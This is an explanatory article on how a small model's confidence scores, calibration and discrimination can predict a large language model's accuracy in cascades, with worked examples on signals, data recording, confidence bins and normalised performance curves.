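# Using a small model's confidence to predict when a large language model will be right

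## What a small model's confidence can and cannot say about a large model

Many text-processing systems can use either a small model or a large language model for the same job. The large model is more capable but costs more per answer. The small model usually gives a confidence score with each answer, and engineers also use that score as a hint about how the large model will do. For example, a firm might sort customer reviews into positive and negative using a sentiment classifier, a small model it has fine-tuned (trained further) on reviews that people had already labelled. For one review, the classifier outputs "positive, 0.62". Before a large model labels the same review, the firm would like to know whether the 0.62 carries any information about the large model's label, and whether it should change what the firm does next.

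*Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts a classifier's label and confidence into a large model's prompt, for tasks that include sentiment analysis. A more common arrangement is the cascade, which *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes as a sequence of models of rising cost, with a rule for deciding after each one whether to stop or call the next. Both arrangements use one model's confidence as evidence about another model. This works in some cases, depending on what exactly the confidence is meant to predict.

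### Where the 0.62 comes from

The last layer of a classifier of this kind produces a raw score for each label rather than a probability, and the score can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the review gets 1.00 for "positive" and 0.51 for "negative". A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 2.72 and 1.67, and then divides each result by their total, 4.38. "Positive" gets 0.62 and "negative" gets 0.38. The classifier outputs the label with the larger share. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual practice of calling that share the confidence, because people hope it is the probability that the answer is right.

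With only two labels, the top share cannot fall below 0.5, so 0.62 is close to the minimum. If the classifier chose among twenty topics, the minimum would be 0.05, and 0.62 would indicate much more confidence.

The probability also depends on the size of the raw scores, which is a by-product of training. Doubling both scores would leave the label unchanged but move this review from 0.62 to 0.73. Only a test on labelled reviews can compare either number with how often the classifier is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a classifier of film reviews gave its wrong answers an average top probability of 0.74. Its wrong answers still tended to get lower numbers than its right ones, so the numbers were useful for sorting answers even though they were unreliable as literal probabilities.

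### Calibration and discrimination

One of those two ways of judging a confidence score is calibration, the match between the confidence and the frequency of right answers. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a well-calibrated model that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, should get about 80 of them right. Calibration is a property of groups of items, because any single label is either right or wrong. If the firm's classifier were well calibrated, about 62% of the labels would be right among many reviews labelled at 0.62.

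Discrimination is the ability of the score to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for a tie. For the firm's classifier, this means comparing reviews it labelled correctly with reviews it labelled incorrectly. Only the order of the scores matters. If the firm doubled every raw score in its two-label classifier, the confidence of every review would rise, except those at exactly 0.5, but the order would stay the same. Discrimination would therefore not change, though calibration could change a great deal.

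The opposite combination, perfect calibration with no discrimination, is easy to build. A classifier that is right on 70% of reviews and outputs 0.70 for every one is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong labels the same confidence. A firm that accepts labels above 0.6 will accept everything, and one that accepts labels above 0.8 will accept nothing. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) calls a system like this "mostly useless". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 0.6, and argues that anyone who wants to filter out a model's errors needs discrimination above all. If next month's reviews are more sarcastic and accuracy drops to 60%, the constant 0.70 will also be too high, and the classifier will no longer be calibrated.

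A large model can state nearly the same confidence for every item. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six large models had to pick which of several answers a seventeen-year-old had written. DeepSeek V4's stated confidences clustered tightly around 88 out of 100, and the paper concludes that they carried almost no information about individual items. A narrow range does not prove this by itself, because small differences in confidence can still track correctness. A score that only moved between 0.87 and 0.88 would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly if every right answer got 0.88 and every wrong one got 0.87.

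### Three questions about one score

All of this concerns the small model's own answers. Once a large model is involved, the small model's confidence can be judged by how well it predicts any of three things: whether the small model is right, whether the large model is right, or how much more accurate the large model is than the small one on the same items. This difference in accuracy is the gain from deferral, which means passing an item from the small model to the large one.

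A good answer to one of these questions doesn't necessarily carry over to the others. The following example uses invented figures to compare three imaginary large models. The firm's classifier is right on 60% of its low-confidence reviews and 95% of its high-confidence ones.

| Large model | Right on low-confidence reviews | Right on high-confidence reviews | Gain from deferral, low | Gain from deferral, high |
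|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 96% | 96% | +36 points | +1 point |
| Fails on the same reviews | 63% | 98% | +3 points | +3 points |
| Worse on the difficult reviews | 50% | 97% | −10 points | +2 points |

The classifier's confidence predicts whether the classifier is right equally well in every row, because the large model doesn't affect either one. For the large model that is strong throughout, the classifier's confidence is useless for predicting when the large model will be right, but it is an excellent guide to where the large model is worth paying for. For the large model that fails on the same reviews as the classifier, accuracy rises steeply with the classifier's confidence, but the firm gains the same three points whichever reviews it pays to send. With the last model, sending the low-confidence reviews onward would lower accuracy.

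The classifier computed its confidence of 0.62 without any access to the large model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, argue that the link between a small model's confidence and a large model's accuracy can only be indirect, through difficulty that the two models share. A review that praises the hotel and complains about the staff may well be hard for both. A review in Urdu may be hard for a classifier trained on English but easy for the large model, while a review full of the firm's own product slang may be easy for the classifier but hard for the large model. The small model's low confidence is a warning about the large model only for items like the mixed review, so the strength of the warning depends on how many of the firm's difficult reviews are of that sort.

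A small model's confidence can be compared with how often the small model is right (own calibration) or with how often the large model is right (cross-model calibration). Good own calibration does not guarantee good cross-model calibration. For example, a classifier could be right to attach 0.62 to a group of reviews, because it labels 62% of them correctly, while the large model scores 96% on the same group. Discrimination also depends on which model's errors are being predicted. On school mathematics problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that a signal built from a small model's disagreement with itself ranked that model's own errors well (0.871, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), the errors that the large model would repair less well (0.734), and the large model's errors worst (0.639).

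### Which decision needs which answer

When there is no large model to fall back on, accepting the small model's answer is a decision about whether the small model is right. The alternative is to abstain, which means withholding the answer and leaving the item open or giving it to a person. Coverage is the share of items that still get an answer. How high the confidence must be depends on how much harm a mistake does. Subramani and colleagues work this out for software agents that take actions on a user's behalf. If a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains, the agent should act when its confidence is above 0.5. If a wrong action loses nine times as much, it should act only above 0.9. The 0.62 confidence would exceed only the first threshold. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly contrasts a coding assistant, whose mistakes later tests will catch, with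 an autonomous vehicle, which can act only on high confidence.

Thresholds of this sort need calibrated confidence, because they treat the confidence as a true probability and weigh it against a cost. A firm that just wants a person to check the fifth of its reviews with the lowest confidence needs only discrimination.

To decide whether to trust or withhold the large model's answer, the firm needs a score that predicts whether that answer is right. The interfaces through which companies sell their most capable models often hide the models' own probabilities, so *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses probabilities from a smaller, openly available model. That model reads the action the large model proposes and scores it, whereas the firm's sentiment classifier scored its own label before the large model had produced anything. The classifier's 0.62 for "positive" therefore can't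 show whether the two models agree. Once the large model's label arrives, the firm can narrow this gap by looking up the classifier's probability for that label. If the label is "negative", that probability is 0.38 and exactly one of the models is right, since there are only two labels, while if it is "positive", both models are right or both are wrong.

Whether to pay for the large model depends on the gain from deferral. Deferral resembles abstention in that the system declines to use the small model's answer, but *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes deferral as the more general idea, in which the rejected item goes to another expert. That expert can also be wrong, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) base their whole method on this in *Signed Rescue Routing*. Deferral helps when the large model corrects a mistake and does harm when the large model replaces a right answer with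 a wrong one. If both models are right, or both wrong, deferral costs money without changing whether the answer is right. Even a confidence score that identifies the small model's mistakes perfectly cannot separate the ones the large model will correct from the ones it will repeat.

Jitkrittum and colleagues derive a rule for two-model cascades that defers to the large model when its chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost of the call, expressed on the same scale. Most cascades instead defer whenever the small model's confidence falls below a threshold, which ignores the large model's errors. This simpler rule loses nothing if the large model is equally reliable on every item, as in the top row of the table, but it is less sound when some items are too hard for both models. The gain from deferring can then be greatest on items of middling difficulty, because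 the small model can handle the easy ones and the large model may also fail on the hardest. A rule that starts from the lowest confidence will then use its first calls on items where the large model may help little. How much this matters seems to vary with the task. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that small-model confidence could identify correctable errors in topic classification but was close to chance on a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning.

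Deferral determines which items reach the large model, but not what its prompt contains. In the alone condition, the large model receives only the review. In the shown condition, it also receives the classifier's answer, with or without the confidence. An override occurs when the large model's final label differs from the one in its prompt. If the two models answer separately, a difference between their labels is a disagreement, not an override. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) also count overrides this way in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, as the share of final predictions that differ from the small model's.

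The 0.62 can predict the large model's correctness for different reasons in the two conditions. In the alone condition, it can do so only through features of the review that make it easy or difficult for both models. In the shown condition, the large model may also follow the label in its prompt. A large model that always copied the classifier would be right on exactly the same reviews, so the classifier's confidence would predict both models' correctness equally well. The firm would then have paid for an answer it already had.

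## Choosing a confidence signal and recording the data

To measure how well the classifier's confidence predicts whether the large model's answers are right, the firm has to run both models on the same reviews and record one row of data for each review. Here is an invented row.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and task | Review 417, "Lovely hotel, shame about the staff"; sentiment, two labels |
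| True label | Negative |
| Small model's answer | Positive |
| Small model's confidence | 0.62 for "positive", 0.38 for "negative"; raw scores 1.00 and 0.51 |
| Large model's answer, alone condition | Negative |
| Large model's answer, shown condition | Positive |
| Versions | Exact name of each model, prompt, settings, date |

In this row, the large model was right on its own and wrong after it saw the classifier's label. The firm needs both columns to notice this change. If it does not plan to put the classifier's answer into the prompt, it can leave out the shown condition.

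These rows are needed because overall accuracies don't show how the two models' errors overlap. Suppose the classifier is right on 70 of 100 reviews and the large model on 80. If the large model corrects 10 of the classifier's mistakes and makes no new ones, even a perfect choice between the models for each review would get only 80 right. But if it corrects 30 and makes 20 new mistakes, a perfect choice would get all 100 right. Pishehvar and colleagues kept both models' results for each of their 250 school mathematics problems. The small model was right on 37.2%, the large model on 48.4%, and at least one of them on 57.2%.

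The record should also include the full text of each answer. On a set of factual questions, Pishehvar and colleagues' software at first graded only the last sentence of each answer, so it marked an answer wrong if the right name came earlier. Grading the whole text raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28% on a small trial sample. For multiple-choice questions, the order of the options also matters. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found that the right option came first in all 817 questions of one version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Before Shen shuffled the options, a model that always chose A would have got a perfect score.

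Some answers will be unreadable, and the firm should keep those rows and mark them. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) could not read 18.8% of the replies to questions that the models got right and 10.1% of the replies to those they got wrong. Dropping the unreadable replies would therefore have made the models look less accurate than they were. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* is a good example of how to record versions, because its published data include the exact model names, the access dates and the order in which each model saw the texts.

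### Why the items must be new to the small model

A fine-tuned classifier may give its training reviews high confidence only because it was trained on their labels. Some of them will be mixed reviews that would have got a confidence of about 0.62 if they had been new. The large model is still as likely to get these wrong, so its accuracy on the classifier's high-confidence reviews falls, and the link between confidence and large-model accuracy looks weaker than it will be in use. The classifier also looks almost perfect on its training reviews, which makes the gain from deferral look small or negative.

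The firm should therefore hold these reviews out of training, along with near-copies of them, such as the same complaint posted on two sites. It also needs to choose a signal or threshold on one set of reviews and report the result on another. Shen set aside 200 questions from each of two tests for making these choices and reported results on the other 1,271 and 617. It can be hard to know what text a small language model was trained on. That text may have included a public test, so the firm's own recent reviews are safer.

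### Signals from label probabilities

Three common signals come directly from the probabilities that a classifier gives to its labels. The simplest is the top-class probability, such as the 0.62. The margin is the gap between the top two classes:

margin = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the largest probability and p₂ the next largest. Entropy uses every label, and measures how evenly the probability spreads over them:

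H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so the firm has to negate it before using it as a confidence score.

With two labels, the three signals always rank reviews in the same order. The review at 0.62 has a margin of 0.24 and an entropy of 0.96 bits, and any review with a higher top probability has a larger margin and a lower entropy. With three labels, the signals can disagree. Suppose a classifier that sorts complaints into billing, delivery and returns gives complaint A the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and complaint B 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The top probability is the same for both. Complaint B ranks as more confident by margin (0.25 against 0.05), but complaint A does by entropy, because its entropy is lower (1.23 bits against 1.50).

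A firm that stores the probability of every label can compute all three signals later without running the model again. It should store the probabilities unrounded, or store the raw scores, because 0.9991 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00. Rounding can affect most of the data. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model's confidence was above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions, and it got only 65.6% of those right. Ranking those questions by confidence requires the digits beyond the second decimal place.

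### Signals from a written answer

A small language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Software usually adds their logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

summed log-probability = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens. Each token's probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and longer answers tend to get lower sums whether or not they are right. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of about 0.12. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Model Cascades* that a system using this sum will tend to pass longer answers to the large model regardless of quality.

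The usual remedy is to divide the answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens. Both answers in the example then score the same. But the average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model names a capital city in a ten-token sentence, giving the name a probability of 0.30 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99. The average log-probability corresponds to a probability of 0.88 per token. If the model had written only the name, the figure would have been 0.30. Gupta and colleagues found that averaging can over-correct and send the shorter answers to the large model instead. They also tried using the lowest token probability or another quantile, but no single choice worked best on every task.

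Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured both distortions in Llama 3.1 8B. The summed score made longer answers look less certain and the average made them look more certain, even in translation, where quality hardly changed with length. Their method fits a straight line to the scores against answer length and keeps only the part of each score that the line doesn't explain. In mathematics, longer solutions were in fact less accurate, so removing the whole trend would also have removed useful information. There the method needs graded answers to separate the real effect of length from the distortion. A firm can easily check for the problem by adding the number of tokens to each row.

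These signals need no further model call once the small model has answered, but they do need its token probabilities.

### Asking the model about its answer

If the firm can only see text, it can ask the small model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. This takes only a few tokens, but small models tend to state nearly the same number every time. Cacioli put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, usually used to measure its size). On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers. Shen's eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, had median stated confidences between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests. The larger ones looked better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate, which brought their accuracy closer to a stated confidence that barely changed with size.

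Shen also measured the discrimination of the stated numbers, usually reported as AUROC. It was close to 0.5, the same as guessing, for models below 2 billion parameters and at most 0.66 for the rest.

Cacioli suggests first rejecting any signal that has fewer than three distinct values or has more than 95% of its values on the same side of 0.5. This check is sensible for stated percentages, but it would reject the top probability from any two-label classifier, because that probability can't fall below 0.5.

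Self-evaluation also asks the model, but takes the number from its token probabilities. The small model answers, then sees its answer in a second prompt and has to judge it with "yes" or "no". The score is often called P(True):

P(True) = p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "no" has 0.15, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. This requires one short extra call and access to the token probabilities.

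In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) asks the model a similar question before it answers, namely whether it is confident that it can answer correctly. This took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds on average, against 1.5 to 4.8 seconds to write an answer and average its log-probabilities, so asking first can save the firm from generating an answer it would have thrown away. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can also supply a score, but they need labelled examples.

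### Asking the same question several times

An unsure model may give different answers to the same question when it samples its tokens at random. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. The firm samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters and a question with four options. Five samples gave the answers D, A, B, D and C. D has two of the five, a share of 0.4, and the others have 0.2 each:

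H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.529 + 1.393 = 1.922 bits

This is the highest entropy possible with five samples and four options. It was above Mudgal's threshold of 1.343 bits, so the question went to a larger model, which gave the right answer, B. If all five samples had agreed, the entropy would have been 0. Only six entropy values are possible in this setup, so many questions will have the same score.

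Longer answers have to be compared by meaning. Pishehvar and colleagues group two answers together if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. Their first attempt failed on a question about the capital of Australia. Several samples gave Canberra but added different invented details, so none implied the others and the entropy was near its maximum. They now extract the short answer before comparing.

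Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a question on which all five samples gave the same wrong answer, so the entropy was 0. The weakness is most serious where models have learned a common misconception. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

It is also the most expensive signal here, because the small model has to produce every sample before the system can decide anything. Pishehvar and colleagues count the cost per question in small-model answers as

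cost = k + rγ

where k is the number of samples, r the share of questions passed on, and γ the cost of one large-model answer. They took γ to be 12, because their large model had about twelve times as many parameters. With ten samples and 56% of questions passed on, the cost was 16.7, more than the 12 of simply using the large model every time. Five samples ranked the small model's mistakes just as well as ten (0.865 against 0.862) and brought the cost down to 11.6, while three samples did worse (0.791).

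| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability, margin, entropy | Label probabilities | None |
| Summed or average token log-probability | Token probabilities | None once the answer exists |
| Stated number | Text only | A few tokens |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, with random sampling | Several full answers, plus grouping |

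### Do the signals survive in very small models?

Mudgal focuses on models under 3 billion parameters and pairs four small models, of 360 million to 1 billion parameters, with larger ones. Each of the seven pairs was run on five sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions. In 32 of the 35 combinations, the small model's entropy averaged less than 0.01 bits per token, and it was near zero for both right and wrong answers. The models gave very short answers, often a single letter, and assigned each token a probability above 0.999. The evidence is narrower than the count of 35 suggests, because the larger model does not affect the small model's token entropy and only four small models were tested.

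Semantic entropy did better with some small models. When Mudgal used it to decide which questions to pass to the larger model, accuracy on two sets of school science questions rose from 15% to 65% for SmolLM2-360M paired with Phi-3.5-mini. It failed for Gemma3-1B, which repeated the same wrong answers from sample to sample, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero, too low to trigger passing questions on.

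A rise in accuracy is an indirect test of a confidence signal, though, because passing random questions to a much better model would also raise accuracy. Mudgal doesn't compare against random routing. The gain also depended heavily on the choice of larger model. SmolLM2-360M gained 26 points on average with Phi-3.5-mini and 3 points with a larger model from its own family.

The samples are also very small, with 20 to 50 questions for each combination. With 20 questions, each one is worth five percentage points, and a measured accuracy of 40% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 22% to 61%. SmolLM2-360M's score before routing doesn't depend on the larger model it is paired with, yet on the same test it scored 70% in one pairing and 40% in the other. Mudgal calls the findings exploratory, which seems right. Pishehvar and colleagues similarly saw a token-probability signal's score fall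 from 0.857 on 15 questions to 0.43 on 96.

The example with D, A, B, D and C is also odd. Mudgal reports a token entropy of 0.000 for the model's single answer, "D", but if "D" had a probability above 0.999 each time, five samples would almost never contain three other letters. The two measurements probably come from different kinds of output. Ordinary answers took 2 to 120 tokens, while semantic routing typically used about 640 per question, which is what five samples would use if each ran to the 128-token limit. The contrast between the signals may therefore be partly due to the length of the text.

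Two other papers from 2026 used many more questions and found useful information in token probabilities. Nguyen tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on roughly 950 multiple-choice questions and 500 open trivia questions. Average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.650 to 0.714 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.717 to 0.828 on the trivia. This signal did about as well as a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled questions, and much better when the questions changed from one set to the other. The grading was imperfect, since two judging models disagreed on 13% of a sample of answers.

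Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models, from Ministral at 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. On medical exam questions, GPT-4.1 was right about twice as often as Ministral (42% against 20%), but P(True) ranked the two models' answers about equally well (0.639 and 0.652). Average token log-probability also worked for Ministral on these questions, at 0.696. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that how well a model evaluates itself depends little on its size. However, they used the best of nine methods for each model and test, which somewhat inflates every model's scores, and on TruthfulQA Ministral's P(True) was weaker than GPT-4.1's (0.572 against 0.708). Most surprisingly, P(True) for GPT-OSS-120B, a large model, was close to guessing on all three tests.

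Model size may explain only part of the conflict with Mudgal. Neither paper tested a model below 3 billion parameters, but Pishehvar and colleagues' small model was also a Gemma-3 with 1 billion parameters. On mathematics problems with written-out working, its semantic entropy reached the 0.871 mentioned earlier, and even its average token log-probability reached 0.647. Larger models also have the problem, as *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that those tuned to follow instructions often have token-based confidence near 1.

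The form of the answer probably matters more. When a model replies with one letter, only one token can reflect its uncertainty. Kapikiran and colleagues had their models answer in words. Nguyen's models evidently wrote more than a letter too, because the grading program found no clear choice in 74% to 97% of their multiple-choice answers and had to use a judging model. Mathematics problems also have many possible wrong answers, so a guessing model is less likely to repeat the same one.

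The papers also measure different things. Mudgal reports average entropies and tries to set a threshold, while the other two report AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Entropies of 0.0001 and 0.0004 both appear as 0.000 in a table, but they could still separate right answers from wrong ones. Mudgal's averages therefore show that a threshold would be hard to set, but they don't show whether the order of the entropies helps predict which answers are right.

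The firm would be sensible to store two or three signals for every review and compare them on its own data. Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Confident or Seek Stronger* that P(True) tracked one small model's correctness well on arithmetic problems but failed to do so on common-sense questions. The comparison should include the large model's answers. In Pishehvar and colleagues' mathematics test, average token log-probability scored 0.647 on the small model's mistakes but 0.490 on the large model's, no better than guessing.

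## Grouping items by confidence and plotting the large model's performance

To see how the large model's accuracy changes with the classifier's confidence, the firm has to group reviews with similar confidence and calculate the share of each group that the large model labels correctly. The table below shows the results for 1,000 invented reviews, all new to the classifier and each with two possible labels. The large model answered in the alone condition.

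| Confidence bin | Reviews | Mean confidence | Small-model accuracy | Large-model accuracy | 95% interval for the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 50% | 60% | ±10 points |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 56% | 68% | ±9 points |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 66% | 76% | ±7 points |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 78% | 85% | ±5 points |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.96 | 92% | 94% | ±2 points |
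| All | 1,000 | 0.83 | 77.5% | 83.5% | ±2 points |

To build the table, the firm groups the reviews into intervals of the classifier's confidence, called confidence bins. It needs a rule for reviews that fall exactly on a boundary, such as putting 0.80 in the upper bin. For each bin, it divides the number of reviews the large model labelled correctly by the total number of reviews in the bin. Between 0.7 and 0.8, for example, the large model labelled 114 of 150 reviews correctly, or 76%.

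The usual plot of such a table is a reliability diagram. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes it as a plot of a model's accuracy in each bin against its confidence, often with a histogram of the confidences underneath. A diagonal line marks where accuracy equals confidence. The firm's plot also has the small model's confidence on the horizontal axis, but it has the large model's accuracy on the vertical axis. The small model's accuracy is worth adding as a second line.

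Each point should sit at the bin's mean confidence rather than its midpoint, because items can bunch towards one end. The top bin here has a mean of 0.96 and a midpoint of 0.95. The plot should also show how many reviews each point represents. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) does this by making the size of each point proportional to its count.

In the example, the large model's accuracy rises from 60% to 94% across the five bins. The classifier's confidence is therefore quite informative about whether the large model's answers are correct.

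### How certain each point is

The intervals in the last column come from a standard approximation:

interval = a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

*a* is the accuracy in the bin and *n* is the number of reviews. For the lowest bin, √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) is 0.049, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.096, or about 10 percentage points either way. The top bin has more reviews and an accuracy closer to 100%, so its interval is only about 2 points either way.

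These widths limit what the firm can conclude. The 34-point rise from the lowest bin to the highest is uncertain by about 10 points, so it is clearly real. But the 8-point rise between the two lowest bins is uncertain by about 13 points, so another 200 reviews might show no difference between them.

The lowest bins matter most for deciding when to be careful, but they have the least data. To narrow the first interval to 5 points either way, the firm would need about 370 reviews with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. Only one review in ten falls there, so a random sample would have to contain about 3,700. The firm could label far fewer by choosing the extra reviews at random from that bin. The accuracy estimate for the bin would remain unbiased, but the firm must then weight the bins by their normal shares when it computes overall accuracy.

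The approximation fails in small bins and when accuracy is near 100%. If the large model got all 20 reviews in a bin right, the formula would give an interval of zero width. The Clopper–Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities and gives an interval of 83% to 100% for the same bin. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022) uses this method to put bands on calibration curves.

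Published diagrams often include points based on very few samples. *CALIBER* (2026) leaves out bins with fewer than 10 samples, but even 10 give an imprecise estimate, since 6 right out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 26% to 88%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from prediction markets, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on only 70% of the 20 predictions it made with 90% confidence or more. The exact interval for its true accuracy runs from about 46% to 88%, so the model was almost certainly overconfident there, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

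All of these intervals assume that the reviews are independent. If 30 of the 100 reviews in a bin are complaints about the same broken lift, the bin contains less information than 100 independent reviews would.

### Where to cut the bins

The example uses equal-width bins, each covering 0.1 of the confidence scale. The main alternative is equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of reviews. With five bins of 200 reviews, the lowest would cover confidences from 0.5 to 0.7, and the large model's accuracy there would be 64%, give or take 7 points. At least two of the other bins would lie entirely above 0.9.

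Equal-width bins show more detail where the classifier is unsure, but the accuracy estimates there have wide intervals. A crowded top bin can also hide differences in accuracy. The 94% in the example could combine 88% on 200 reviews with 98.8% on the other 250, which would matter to a firm that wanted to leave only the safest labels unchecked. Equal-count bins would separate at least some of those reviews.

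Statisticians tend to prefer bins with equal counts. According to *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024), most of the literature on reliability diagrams favours bins with roughly equal error bars. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose true calibration they knew and found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates of calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) than equal-width bins. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), a study of cascades, plots each model's accuracy in 15 equal-count bins.

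Equal-count bins work badly when many items have the same confidence, which is rare with a classifier's unrounded probabilities but normal with stated percentages. Dai and Wang (2026) report in *Beyond 0–100* that GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of exactly 95 for 42.1% of its answers. Ten equal-count bins would split those answers arbitrarily across at least five bins. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5.2's calibration error was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-count bins, for the same answers and stated confidences. For stated percentages, it is simpler to give each common value its own bin.

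The number of bins also matters. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives an example using rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Dividing the same 86 forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 bins, with about nine forecasts per bin on average, produced very different diagrams, and one had a sharp spike that the others lacked. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Their paper describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice, but nearly half of those would be empty for two-label tasks, where confidence starts at 0.5. The firm should start its bins at 0.5 for these tasks, and use few enough bins to keep a reasonable number of items in each.

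Some methods avoid choosing bins by hand. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) draws a smooth curve in which each point is a weighted average of nearby items. This still requires choosing how close items must be to count as nearby, which plays the same role as bin width. Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. Wherever accuracy drops from one group of items to the next, it merges the groups until the drop disappears, which sets the number and position of the bins automatically.

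Isotonic regression is reasonable for a model's own accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues argue that training should normally produce a model that is right more often when it is more confident. But that argument doesn't cover a second model that wasn't involved in the training. Suppose the large model got 90% right where the classifier's confidence was between 0.8 and 0.9 but only 80% where it was above 0.9, because many of the classifier's most confident reviews contained the firm's own product slang. With the counts in the example, isotonic regression would merge the two bins and draw a flat line at 83%, hiding the drop the firm would want to find. Ordinary bins are therefore the better starting point for cross-model plots. Drawing the plot twice, with different bins, is an easy way to check whether its shape can be trusted.

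### Normalised performance curves

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks because 60% accuracy is poor with two labels but impressive with twenty. Researchers often rescale the large model's performance in each bin so that several tasks or models can share one axis, which gives a normalised performance curve. The choice of scale can make the same results look very different, as the running example shows under three common methods.

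| Confidence bin | Accuracy | Min-max | Divided by overall accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 76% | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 85% | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 94% | 1 | 1.13 | 0.88 |

Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest accuracy on the curve from each bin's accuracy, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. For the second bin, this is (0.68 − 0.60) ÷ (0.94 − 0.60) = 0.24. The lowest point always becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, however close together they were.

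Suppose the firm tries a steadier large model on the same 1,000 reviews, and it gets 91%, 92%, 92%, 93% and 94% right in the five bins. Its min-max curve is 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. On the plot, its 3-point rise is as tall as the other model's 34-point rise. The 3-point rise could also easily be due to chance, because the difference between the lowest and highest bins is uncertain by about 6 points. A firm that saw only the normalised curves might check the low-confidence answers of both models, but for the steadier model this would find few more errors than checking answers at random.

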